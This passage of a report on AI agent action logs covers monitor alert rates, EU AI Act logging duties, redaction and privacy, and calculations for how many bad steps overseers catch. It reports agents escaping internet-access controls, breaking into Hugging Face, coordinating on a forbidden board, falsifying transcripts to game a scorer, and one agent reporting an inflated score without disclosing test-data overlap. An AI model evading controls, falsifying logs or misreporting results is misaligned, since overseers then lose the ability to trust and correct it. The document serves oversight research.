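| Monitor | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed sessions | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, original log | 46 | 324 | 54 | 12% |
| GLM-5.3, with graph | 54 | 144 | 46 | 27% |
| Luna, with graph | 94 | 756 | 6 | 11% |

With the graph, an overseer who follows GLM-5.3's alerts opens 198 sessions instead of 1,000 and finds 54 of the 100 decisions. Checking the same number of sessions at random would find about 20. The rates come from only 50 sessions of each kind, so the true figures could easily differ by ten percentage points or more.

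### What a reader loses without the log

The saving justifies putting a monitor in front of the log, but not discarding the log or hiding it from the overseer. In the calculation above, 46 decisions get no alert, and without the log nobody could find them later. A page without alerts may also reassure people more than it should, much as wrong green ticks seem to have done in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

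The reader also needs the log to check the alerts. Even the best systems cited none of the right entries in 39% of sessions. Without the log, a reader can't tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken one, and would have to ask the agent or another model.

A monitor's reports also depend on a guess about what the user cares about, so it may classify the deletion of `runs` as routine when the researcher would see the problem at once. Some questions come up only later. If a colleague wants to know who changed a setting in March, a report that nothing unusual happened that month won't show who did it.

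AgentMonBench can't measure how many such steps monitors miss. FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a developer noticed and objected to. Overseers most need help with the decisions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to detect.

Sun and colleagues also tried the graph inside Codex, where it prompted the agent to review its own work at certain points. They ran five tasks once with the review and once without. In one task, Codex added 80 examples to a classifier's training data, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75%. The review traced eight of those examples to the test data. Codex then rejected the improvement and told the user why. Without the review, it reported the higher score and did not mention the overlap. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell how often this works from five selected tasks with one run each.

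### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, investigators had far more to read than there was in any of these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls on their internet access in July, during internal tests of hacking ability, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

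For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent run, and a copy of a message board that the agents weren't supposed to have. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

Reading the messages alone, at ten seconds each, would take one person 194 hours. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day to finish them all in the six days. The team instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", and spent roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI on the investigation.

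The team also used a classifier to sort the messages by purpose, but it was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators merged these two categories in their chart because they couldn't trust the distinction. To estimate how far one coordinating agent's instructions had spread, they drew 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received tasks that came from that agent. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

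That coordinator was an agent named "PHASEONE", but the team first took the name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of a project. They learned what it was only on their third visit. By their estimate, the agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A summary based on the first reading could have listed every message correctly and still obscured who was organising the work.

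The records changed during the investigation. In its first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and in its second, it pointed out gaps. OpenAI responded with a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August. A small part of the agents' communication was still missing, some timestamps had been reconstructed, and the investigators could not explain why many agents had stopped early on 12 July. They also looked only at agents that had used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

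Every design in this section is also vulnerable to falsified logs. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them and found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. The team found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A link from a claim to a falsified entry would lead the reader to a false record, and a monitor would read the false command too. A recorder outside the agents' reach, such as one in the operating system, could provide a second record to compare with the transcript.

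The agents' first message on the main board dates from 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, so it took at most ten days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were involved. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk by OpenAI, that the company found this out when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation, asked it to revoke credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

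According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not check this claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation. If the claim is true, OpenAI already had a monitor that could have raised the alarm but did not apply it effectively to these tests.

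People outside OpenAI have to rely on the published accounts, which are 37 pages long from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited its intellectual property in limiting the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't trace those paraphrases to the transcripts.

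## What laws and standards require, and what complete logs cost in privacy

Outsiders can check a company's account of what an agent did only if someone kept the log. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These duties don't apply yet, rarely specify which fields a log must contain, and won't cover an ordinary coding agent.

### The logging duty and "edited 12 files"

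The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and release it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" (European Commission, *Article 12*). Each system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

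The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches a database for a face. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require these systems to keep images of people they failed to match. That protects bystanders, but an investigator who wants to know why a system missed someone may have no image to test.

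Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which fields to log. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, with one file per applicant. The agent misreads a CV and lowers that applicant's score from 82 to 28, and the log entry for the whole batch reads "Edited 12 files".

| Purpose in Article 12 | What the entry reveals | What else a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
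| Identifying risks | Only that files changed | Which file, the old and new scores, and the text the agent relied on |
| Monitoring by the provider | Whether the agent edits more files than usual | The kind of change and the model version |
| Monitoring by the deployer | That the agent was active | The task, the applicants affected and any approval |

If this entry were the whole log, it would be hard to defend under the first purpose. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets that purpose as identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which can't be done from a count of files. A provider could still argue about the details, because Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system.

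The entry passes this test easily if "Edited 12 files" is only the line on the screen and the log holds the twelve edits, because Article 12 governs how much detail the system records. The detail it displays falls under Article 14, on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system.

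A recruiter who sees only "Edited 12 files" can't detect the wrong score, so the display seems inadequate for this purpose. But Article 14 doesn't require the interface to show all twelve edits by default. A single line flagging the 54-point drop might satisfy the article better than a long list in which the recruiter could overlook it.

Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but they don't have to catch any particular share of errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

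### Six months, for logs under a company's control

*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. If an agent changes a setting on 15 March and the company deletes the log on 15 September, a colleague who asks about the change in October will have no log to check.

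Both articles apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An agent that runs on a customer's computer may keep its log there and send little to the provider. If it also searches the web through the provider's servers, the provider may hold the only detailed record of those searches. Each company has to keep its own part, but the wording doesn't clearly require either to get the other's, so fully reconstructing what the agent did might depend on a contract between them.

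The six-month minimum doesn't apply where other laws provide otherwise, particularly data protection laws. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. EU data protection law separately requires companies to limit what personal data they collect and how long they store it, so the minimum doesn't give them general permission to keep every prompt for years.

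Article 26 adds duties that logging alone can't fulfil. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

### When the duties apply, and to which agents

The duties for the first group of high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them a few days beforehand through the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I.

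According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and medical devices are an example of an Annex I product. The agent that screens applicants would probably be high-risk. The agent that deleted `runs` while tidying a repository would not, nor would one that shops for aquarium passes or sorts a user's email. People who use an agent privately aren't deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

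The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. An assistant that answers questions about a machine's manual would not be a safety component, even if it ran on the machine. The exclusion depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a convenience feature isn't a safety component just because its failure could cause trouble.

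The exclusion doesn't cover an agent that ranks job applicants, because employment is itself on the Annex III list. A general-purpose agent that falls outside the high-risk rules when it renames files can therefore become subject to them when a company adapts it for hiring. If the provider logs only tool names because most of its customers write code, a company that uses the agent for hiring may not have the log fields it needs.

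Inspectors may eventually ask for these records. If one company develops both the model and the agent built on it, the European Union regulation generally has the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervise the agent. The office's inspectors can copy records and demand explanations from the company's staff.

### Technical standards and their defaults

Engineers need a more specific requirement than to log "events relevant for" a purpose. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. The draft covered common logging capabilities and requirements, and included an information model for describing events. A shared model would make logs from different suppliers easier to compare, but a general standard for AI systems can't specify which folder on a researcher's computer holds the only copy of some results.

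OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, works at a more detailed level. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for the fields that describe model requests and tool calls. In the versions published in 2025, which were still marked as under development, the project's default was to leave out prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results because they are often sensitive and can be very large. Developers could choose to record them.

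With those defaults, the log would record only the shell tool's name, an identifier and a duration for call 41 in the clean-up run. It would omit the command `rm -rf build .cache runs`, because the command is an argument. The log would include all 60 calls, but an overseer could not discover the deletion from it, much as with the database log that showed five identical tool names.

The default is reasonable for someone who wants to know why an agent is slow or expensive, because durations and token counts explain most such problems. It is a poor default for oversight, because a team that installs a standard logging library may believe it has an audit trail and learn only after an incident that recording the arguments was optional.

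### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends considerably more than those defaults. Its auditability principle requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions during and after a run. The report recommends that developers record each tool call with its parameters and outcome, and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

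Under the principle, end users should also have interfaces. For these, Bengio and colleagues refer to an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, a list of actions that a user can audit without approving each one as it happens. Investigators can use the full log, and the ledger is short enough for users to read.

A second principle, legibility, is that people should be able to understand the record. Under it, developers should explain the agent's plans and choice of tools, not just list its actions, and deployers should decide which consequential decisions the interface flags as they occur. A group of Chinese developers has similarly committed to showing users the full chain of execution and pointing out critical operations. In the clean-up run, the researcher would still have access to all 60 calls, but the interface would flag call 41.

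These principles fit the evidence on reviewers fairly well, since people often miss a step even with the complete trace open. But they aren't binding, and the report doesn't test whether the recommended interfaces help anyone find errors. It also overstates how much regulators agree. Bengio and colleagues describe a common baseline of automatic, tamper-evident logs that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12, one of their main examples, requires automatic recording but doesn't mention protection against tampering, and the traceability it requires depends on the system's purpose.

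Recording reasoning is the most ambitious part of the proposal. Even when providers don't encrypt the written reasoning, it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, according to research cited in the companion report. An auditor should therefore trust a logged command more than a logged explanation.

### What a complete log gives away

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every step also contains much of what the agent saw. If an agent opens a settings file to find out why a program can't reach its database, the tool result may include the database password. The log then holds a second copy of the password, which is often less well protected and kept longer than the original. If an agent reads a private SSH key, a log that keeps full results makes the theft easy to prove but also exposes the key to anyone who can read the log.

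Bengio and colleagues report that, for this reason, Google treats logs as a target for attackers in its security guidance and advises companies to secure them separately. The risk grows when a company stores many agents' logs in one place. An attacker who breaks into one employee's computer might find a few passwords, but a central log could contain those of the whole staff.

Personal data is harder to keep out of logs than passwords are, because agents often need it for their work. The screening agent reads names, addresses and employment histories, and one CV might mention an illness. A reviewer who wants to know why the score fell needs some of this text, but a developer investigating why the program crashed probably doesn't need the applicant's name.

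Logs also contain evidence about the people who supervise agents. Suppose an employee approves 60 permission requests in 90 seconds. At 1.5 seconds each, the employee can hardly have read them. A safety team could use this record to argue for fewer prompts, but a manager could use it to discipline the employee, even though skimming routine requests is often sensible. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers about the use of a high-risk system, but it doesn't specifically require them to explain what the log could reveal about those workers.

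*When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how organisations work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. That resistance could make the records less complete. If employees expect their employer to examine every prompt, some may switch to a personal account that the company doesn't log, and its records would then lack the prompts that made employees feel most exposed.

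Privacy gets fairly little attention in the public literature on agents. Of the 63 papers and documents examined in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, 37 clearly describe traces or monitoring and only 9 clearly address privacy or surveillance. The sample was hand-picked and one person did most of the coding, so the exact numbers don't matter much. They also cover only what the documents describe, and companies may have privacy protections they haven't published.

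### Different views of one record

*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes keeping one record of each action and deriving a limited view of it for each kind of reader, with the same action identifier in every view. The last column of this table applies the idea to the applicant whose score fell, using the invented identifier A-713.

| Reader | What the view contains | View of action A-713 |
|---|---|---|
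| User | Consequential steps and the current state | "Score lowered from 82 to 28. You can restore it." |
| Operator | Current risk signals and whether anyone has been alerted | "Unusually large change, not yet reviewed" |
| Developer | The detailed sequence of steps and errors | The call that misread the CV, with the name removed |
| Auditor | Permissions, policy and software versions, approvals and overrides | The scoring rules in force, and the absence of any approval |
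| Affected person | The action involving them, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek correction | "An automated step lowered your score", with a contact |

The identifier matters most when these people have to talk to each other. An applicant can quote A-713 in a complaint without seeing the agent's interface, and the auditor can use it to find the edit. If the recruiter gives a different explanation, the auditor can check it against the same record. Without an identifier, the company might look up the wrong edit or answer with a general description of how the agent works.

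Unlike the linked summaries described earlier, the views may not let a reader open the underlying entry. This protects other people's data, but someone has to decide in advance what each reader needs. That will usually be the organisation that runs the agent, which may also be the one accused of a mistake. An affected person who sees only one edit can't check whether the agent made the same error with eleven other applicants. Auditors with wider access would have to look for such patterns.

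Shared identifiers also make views easier to combine. A developer who sees A-713 without a name and then finds the same number in a complaint knows whose CV it was. Removing names from one view therefore gives limited protection unless the company controls who can open the others.

The proposal is sensible but untested. The paper bases it on published documents and three constructed examples, and doesn't report whether users, auditors or affected people could do what they need to with the views. Part of the proposal would be fairly easy to test by giving auditors a view that omits certain fields and checking which seeded errors they can no longer explain.

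The paper also suggests setting retention periods by type of action and preserving the relevant records once a dispute begins. A company could delete records of opened files after the legal minimum period but keep records of score changes until applicants have had time to complain. But someone has to discover the problem before the retention period ends, and an applicant who gets only a rejection may not learn for a long time that an agent changed a score.

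### Redaction and the need to reconstruct a step

Redaction removes or masks part of a log entry. How much this hinders an investigator depends on which part is redacted, as three invented commands show.

| Command | Redacted version | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| `upload --token 9f2c7a --to partner customers.csv` | Token becomes `[partner token]` | Almost nothing |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE name = 'Anna Berg'` | Name becomes `[customer 318]` | The customer's identity, unless the investigator can look it up |
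| `rm -rf build .cache runs` | Folders become `[paths]` | Any sign that the agent deleted results |

An investigator rarely needs the value of a password or access token, because a label is enough to show which credential the agent used and what that credential allowed. The software should remove these values before it writes the log, since hiding them only on the screen leaves them exposed in the stored copy.

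The name in the second command needs more care. If every log replaces Anna Berg's name with the same number, an investigator can see that the agent emailed customer 318 and then deleted her record, without knowing who she is. The company can store the list matching numbers to names separately and restrict access to it. If the software instead writes `[name]` each time, an investigator can't tell from the log whether both steps involved the same customer.

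Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields also applies to redacted values. If the log records approvals, the rule "Never delete a customer without approval" can still be checked after either replacement. The rule "Never delete a customer who has an open order" can be checked only if the order records use the same customer numbers as the log. A designer can check each rule this way before deciding what to mask.

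File paths are the hardest case. They can contain a client's name or the subject of a legal dispute, so a cautious company might mask them all. Masking them all would hide the loss of `runs` as completely as the line "Ran 6 shell commands" does. Replacing only the sensitive part of a path, or storing the full path where few people can read it, takes more effort but keeps the evidence.

Automatic redaction also misses some secrets and masks some harmless text. If a log contains 10,000 copies of passwords and tokens, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 100 behind. A stricter filter would leave fewer but might also mask text that an investigator needs, such as a long file identifier that resembles a token. The log should at least label each removal with the type of data removed, so that a reader doesn't mistake a masked argument for an empty one.

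Deleting personal data can conflict with protection against tampering. In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry breaks the links after it, so a lawful deletion looks like tampering. One remedy is to store the personal text separately and put only a hash of that text combined with a random value in the chain. The company can then delete both the text and the random value without breaking the chain. The log still proves that an entry existed at that point, but no one can reconstruct the deleted text.

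## How to choose and test a level of detail

After a team decides what its log keeps, it has to choose how much of the log an overseer sees by default. A longer display leaves out fewer steps, but overseers overlook more of the steps it shows. Rough numbers help show when each problem matters more.

### A calculation with four probabilities

Each of the four conditions for catching a bad step (recorded, shown, noticed and judged wrong) has its own probability. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of catching the step is their product:

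$$P = P_{recorded} \times P_{shown} \times P_{noticed} \times P_{judged}$$

The next table applies this formula to three displays of a 60-call run, using invented inputs for illustration. A display "shows" a bad step if the display would look different without that step.

| Display | Recorded | Shown | Noticed | Judged wrong | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0.95 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 23% |
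| Grouped list | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Grouped list that exposes risky steps | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 48% |

Plain grouping hides half of the bad steps behind lines such as "Ran 6 shell commands", but readers notice a larger share of the bad steps still visible when they read 12 lines instead of 60. As a result, they catch about as many bad steps as readers of the full list. The third display keeps the groups but gives each risky step its own line, and its readers catch about twice as many bad steps as readers of the full list.

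The small lead of plain grouping over the full list means little, because it would vanish if readers of the full list noticed 35% of bad steps instead of 30%. The third display has a safer lead, since readers of the full list would have to notice 63% to match it. However, the third display needs software that recognises risky steps. If the display showed only 60% of the bad steps, the overseer would catch 32%. Showing 60% may be closer to what current software can do, since the best monitors in AgentMonBench fully identified fewer than half of the disputed decisions.

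A team can replace some of these guesses with measurements. It can estimate the first probability by comparing its action log with an operating-system recording of the same runs, and the second by having a program swap a bad step for a harmless one and check whether the display changes. Measuring the last two requires human reviewers. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nothing was hidden, so the first two probabilities were 1. If producing evidence of the defect counts as noticing it, and recognising it counts as judging, then the third probability is 0.49 (35 of 71 cases) and the fourth is 0.86 (30 of those 35), which multiply to 42%. These figures may not apply to a team's own logs, because reviewing short Python functions is a different task.

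*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates whether an overseer can access the relevant cues from whether the overseer detects them. It also covers whether the cues arrive in time, which the four probabilities do not.

### Adding harm and reading time

The display that catches the most bad steps isn't always the best one, because reading takes time and many mistakes are cheap. Let $b$ be the chance that a run contains a bad step, $H$ the harm it does, and $T$ the cost of reading the display. If catching the step prevents all of its harm, the expected loss per run is

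$$L = b \times H \times (1 - P) + T$$

Suppose one run in 100 contains a bad step and each line takes ten seconds to read. The full list has 60 lines, the grouped list 12, and the list that exposes risky steps 15. The harm is either an hour of lost work or, as with the deletion of `runs`, six 40-hour weeks.

| Display | Caught | Reading time | Expected loss, one hour at stake | Expected loss, six weeks at stake |
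|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 min | 0.6 min | 144 min |
| Full list | 23% | 10 min | 10.5 min | 121 min |
| Full list, careful reader | 46% | 10 min | 10.3 min | 88 min |
| Grouped list | 27% | 2 min | 2.4 min | 108 min |
| Grouped list that exposes risky steps | 48% | 2.5 min | 2.8 min | 78 min |

The careful reader notices 60% of the bad steps in the full list instead of 30%. With plain grouping, this reader would catch only 38% even if they noticed every bad step in the grouped list. Under these assumptions, the eight extra minutes spent reading the full list are worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 70 hours of work. With six weeks at stake, the full list saves about 20 minutes more per run than plain grouping.

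When only an hour is at stake, not reading the log takes the least time overall, because reading it takes ten minutes and the average run loses 36 seconds.

The least certain input is $b$. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched for patterns of irreversible commands and found about one matching call for every five logged sessions. If one in twenty of those calls did serious damage, there would be about one damaging call per 100 sessions, as assumed here. Nobody has measured that share, and the patterns miss other kinds of harm.

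The formula also assumes that an overseer who catches a step can still stop or undo it. If only a share $r$ of the harm is still avoidable when the overseer catches the step, $P$ becomes $r \times P$. If a researcher reads about the deletion after the only copies are gone, $r$ is zero for that run. The total for the best display in the table would then be 146.5 minutes, slightly more than with no review, although the researcher might prevent the same mistake next time. An interface therefore has to show irreversible steps before they run.

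### Ranking steps by consequence

To expose risky steps, a designer needs a way to rank steps by how consequential they are. That depends mostly on whether the user can undo the step, whether the user asked for it, whether it relies on an assumption the user hasn't seen, and how many people, files or systems it affects.

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Reach | Departure from the request | Unstated assumption |
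|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open `config.py` | Nothing to undo | One file | None | None |
| Rename a module | Yes, with version control | One project | None | None |
| `rm -rf build .cache runs` | Not for `runs` | 300 result files | The user asked only for a tidy-up | `runs` is leftover output |
| Email a draft to customers | No | Everyone on the list | The user asked only for a draft | The draft is ready to send |
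| Use non-resident ticket prices | Yes, by recalculating | One answer | None | The family lives elsewhere |

The type of command is a poor substitute for these questions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command usually gives the agent more direct power over files and programs, but it is often easier to audit than a click because its text describes the operation.

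If each question is scored from 0 to 3, steps can be ranked by their highest single score. Adding the scores can put steps in the wrong order. Suppose an agent deletes one irreplaceable file during a clean-up that the user requested. The step scores 3 for reversibility and 0 for everything else. Reformatting forty files without being asked might score 1 on all four questions, so its total of 4 would put it above the deletion. When two steps tie, the less reversible one can rank higher, since the overseer has less time to catch it.

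Software can answer part of the first two questions by checking whether version control tracks a folder, whether a backup exists, or whether an email address belongs to someone outside the company. If these checks are inconclusive, the software should treat the step as irreversible, which will add some unnecessary lines to the log. The third question requires a comparison with the user's request, which a language model can attempt but may get wrong.

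Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, because the agent may not treat them as decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that their agent consistently assumed the family lived in Washington State when it looked up a children's museum, but not when it looked up the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website made visitors tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have done whatever each site made easiest. An interface could therefore look for options that the agent left at their default and list those that change the answer.

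The ranking also needs a limit on length. If it flags 30 of 60 calls, the overseer still has to read half of them. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the assumptions ordered by importance. With that order, a reader who stops early would at least have seen the most useful ones.

### An importance measure from game-playing agents

Research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, offers a formula for choosing what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to help people judge an agent from a few short clips. Their method uses the agent's Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its usual strategy. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst available actions:

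$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For example, if Pac-Man's expected score is 500 points for turning left in an empty corridor and 490 for turning right, the importance is 10. Next to a ghost, where the expected scores are 500 for one direction and 40 for the other, it is 460.

The program runs the agent through simulated games and keeps the five most important situations so far, replacing the least important one whenever a more important one comes up. Each clip covers 40 consecutive game states, so viewers also see what led to the situation and what followed. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, which keeps the summary from showing five nearly identical encounters with a ghost.

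Amir and Amir tested the method with three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two agents and chose one to play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. For example, if half the viewers chose correctly with random clips, about 70% would do so with HIGHLIGHTS.

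In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which shows more varied clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had a clear advantage over HIGHLIGHTS only for the two agents hardest to tell apart. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

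These are good results for a selective display, and later studies such as *From Actions to Words* (2025) still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. But the formula doesn't transfer directly to an action log. A coding agent based on a language model usually has no Q-values, because it writes its next command without calculating an expected reward for every alternative. Even with Q-values, the formula would work poorly when there are many possible actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. Pac-Man has at most four moves, but an agent with a shell could erase the whole project at any step. The worst possible action would therefore always be terrible, and opening a harmless file would get about the same importance score as call 41.

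Another problem is that the agent judges importance by its own values. If it mistakes `runs` for leftover output, it will expect to lose nothing by deleting the folder, so the formula would give the step little weight when the user most needs to see it. Amir and Amir also warn that a poor agent may not recognise the situations people consider important.

The participants also had an easier job than an overseer, because they had to decide which agent played better rather than whether a particular move was wrong. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that agents of very different ability can look similar in such summaries if they act alike in the important situations.

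Logs may be more useful if they compare the step with a sensible alternative instead of the worst possible one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CoVIZ, an algorithm that compares the outcome of an agent's action with the outcome of a different action. For call 41, the natural alternative is `rm -rf build .cache`, and the two outcomes differ by 300 result files. Someone other than the agent would have to decide what those files are worth.

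### Why random spot checks find so little

Without a ranking, an overseer might read a few entries at random. The median session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions. In a run of that length, an overseer who reads 10 entries has a 17% chance (10/59) of opening one particular bad step. The overseer would have to read 30 entries for a better-than-even chance and 54 for a 90% chance.

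A reader who opens the entry for a bad step must still notice the problem and judge it correctly. If the log records 95% of bad steps, and a reader who opens only ten entries at random notices 90% of the bad steps among them and judges 80% of those correctly, the reader catches about 12% of all bad steps, half the figure for the full list in the first table. If a run contains two bad steps, the chance of opening at least one rises only to 31%.

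Random checks work much better for faults that an agent repeats. If an agent makes the same mistake once in each of 20 runs, someone who reads 10 random entries from every run has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. Random checks are a reasonable way to learn about an agent's habits, but they won't reliably protect a particular folder.

A team can also measure what a ranking misses by regularly reading random entries that the software did not flag. If it reads 300 and finds no consequential steps, the true share among unflagged entries is probably below 1%, assuming the readers would have recognised such steps. With thousands of entries a week, even a share below 1% could mean dozens of missed steps, so the team should keep checking.

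### A test that varies only the grouping

The invented probabilities can't settle whether grouping helps. The missing experiment on grouping could, and it might run as follows:

1. Collect logs of real runs and make two versions of each, one harmless and one with a seeded error. For the clean-up run, the versions would differ only in whether call 41 deletes `runs`.
2. Prepare each version as a full list, a plain grouped list and a grouped list that exposes risky steps. Keep everything else the same.
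3. Assign displays at random and balance their order. No reviewer should see the same run twice.
4. Ask whether anything in the run needs correcting, and if so, which step.
5. Record detection, false alarms, time, and confidence after each answer.

The seeded errors should include several kinds, such as a lost folder, a message to the wrong person, a failed backup and a false assumption. A pilot may not show which errors are hard to find. Dissanayake and colleagues found large differences between defects in their experiment that hadn't appeared when they piloted the tasks.

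*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with much of this design, but with five language models as reviewers instead of people. Each task recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or violated exactly one, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed any violation. The researchers varied only whether each customer review named the restaurant and how the recommending assistant's checks were described, from no description to a detailed account with a false claim of verification.

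As the description became more detailed, wrong rejections of good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected of the five models, though two models hardly changed. A test that measured only detection would have missed this, because the models rejected between 99% and 100% of the bad recommendations with every description. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced the wrong rejections but did not eliminate them. These results are weak evidence of how people would react, but they are another good reason to include harmless runs in any test.

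To separate better judgement from greater suspicion, Chen and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let $h$ be the share of bad runs that reviewers reject, $f$ the share of good runs that they reject, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h) + z(f)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that reviewers distinguish good from bad runs better, and a lower $c$ means that they reject more readily. Suppose reviewers with the full list reject 50% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, while reviewers with a grouped list reject 70% and 22%. The grouped-list reviewers catch 20 percentage points more of the bad runs mostly because they reject more readily. Their $c$ is 0.12 rather than 0.64, while $d'$ is nearly the same for both lists (1.30 for the grouped list and 1.28 for the full one). Grouping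 may still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

A reviewer can also reject a bad run for the wrong reason, so the test should count a detection only if the reviewer identifies the seeded step. Clicks and typing are poor substitutes for this measure. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it. Their eye movements didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

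If two displays have the same detection rate, the one that leaves people less sure when they are wrong is safer. It would also help to ask reviewers how thoroughly they think they checked. Dissanayake and colleagues found that ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for silent defects that participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed, although the ratings were more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people.

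### How many judgements a test needs

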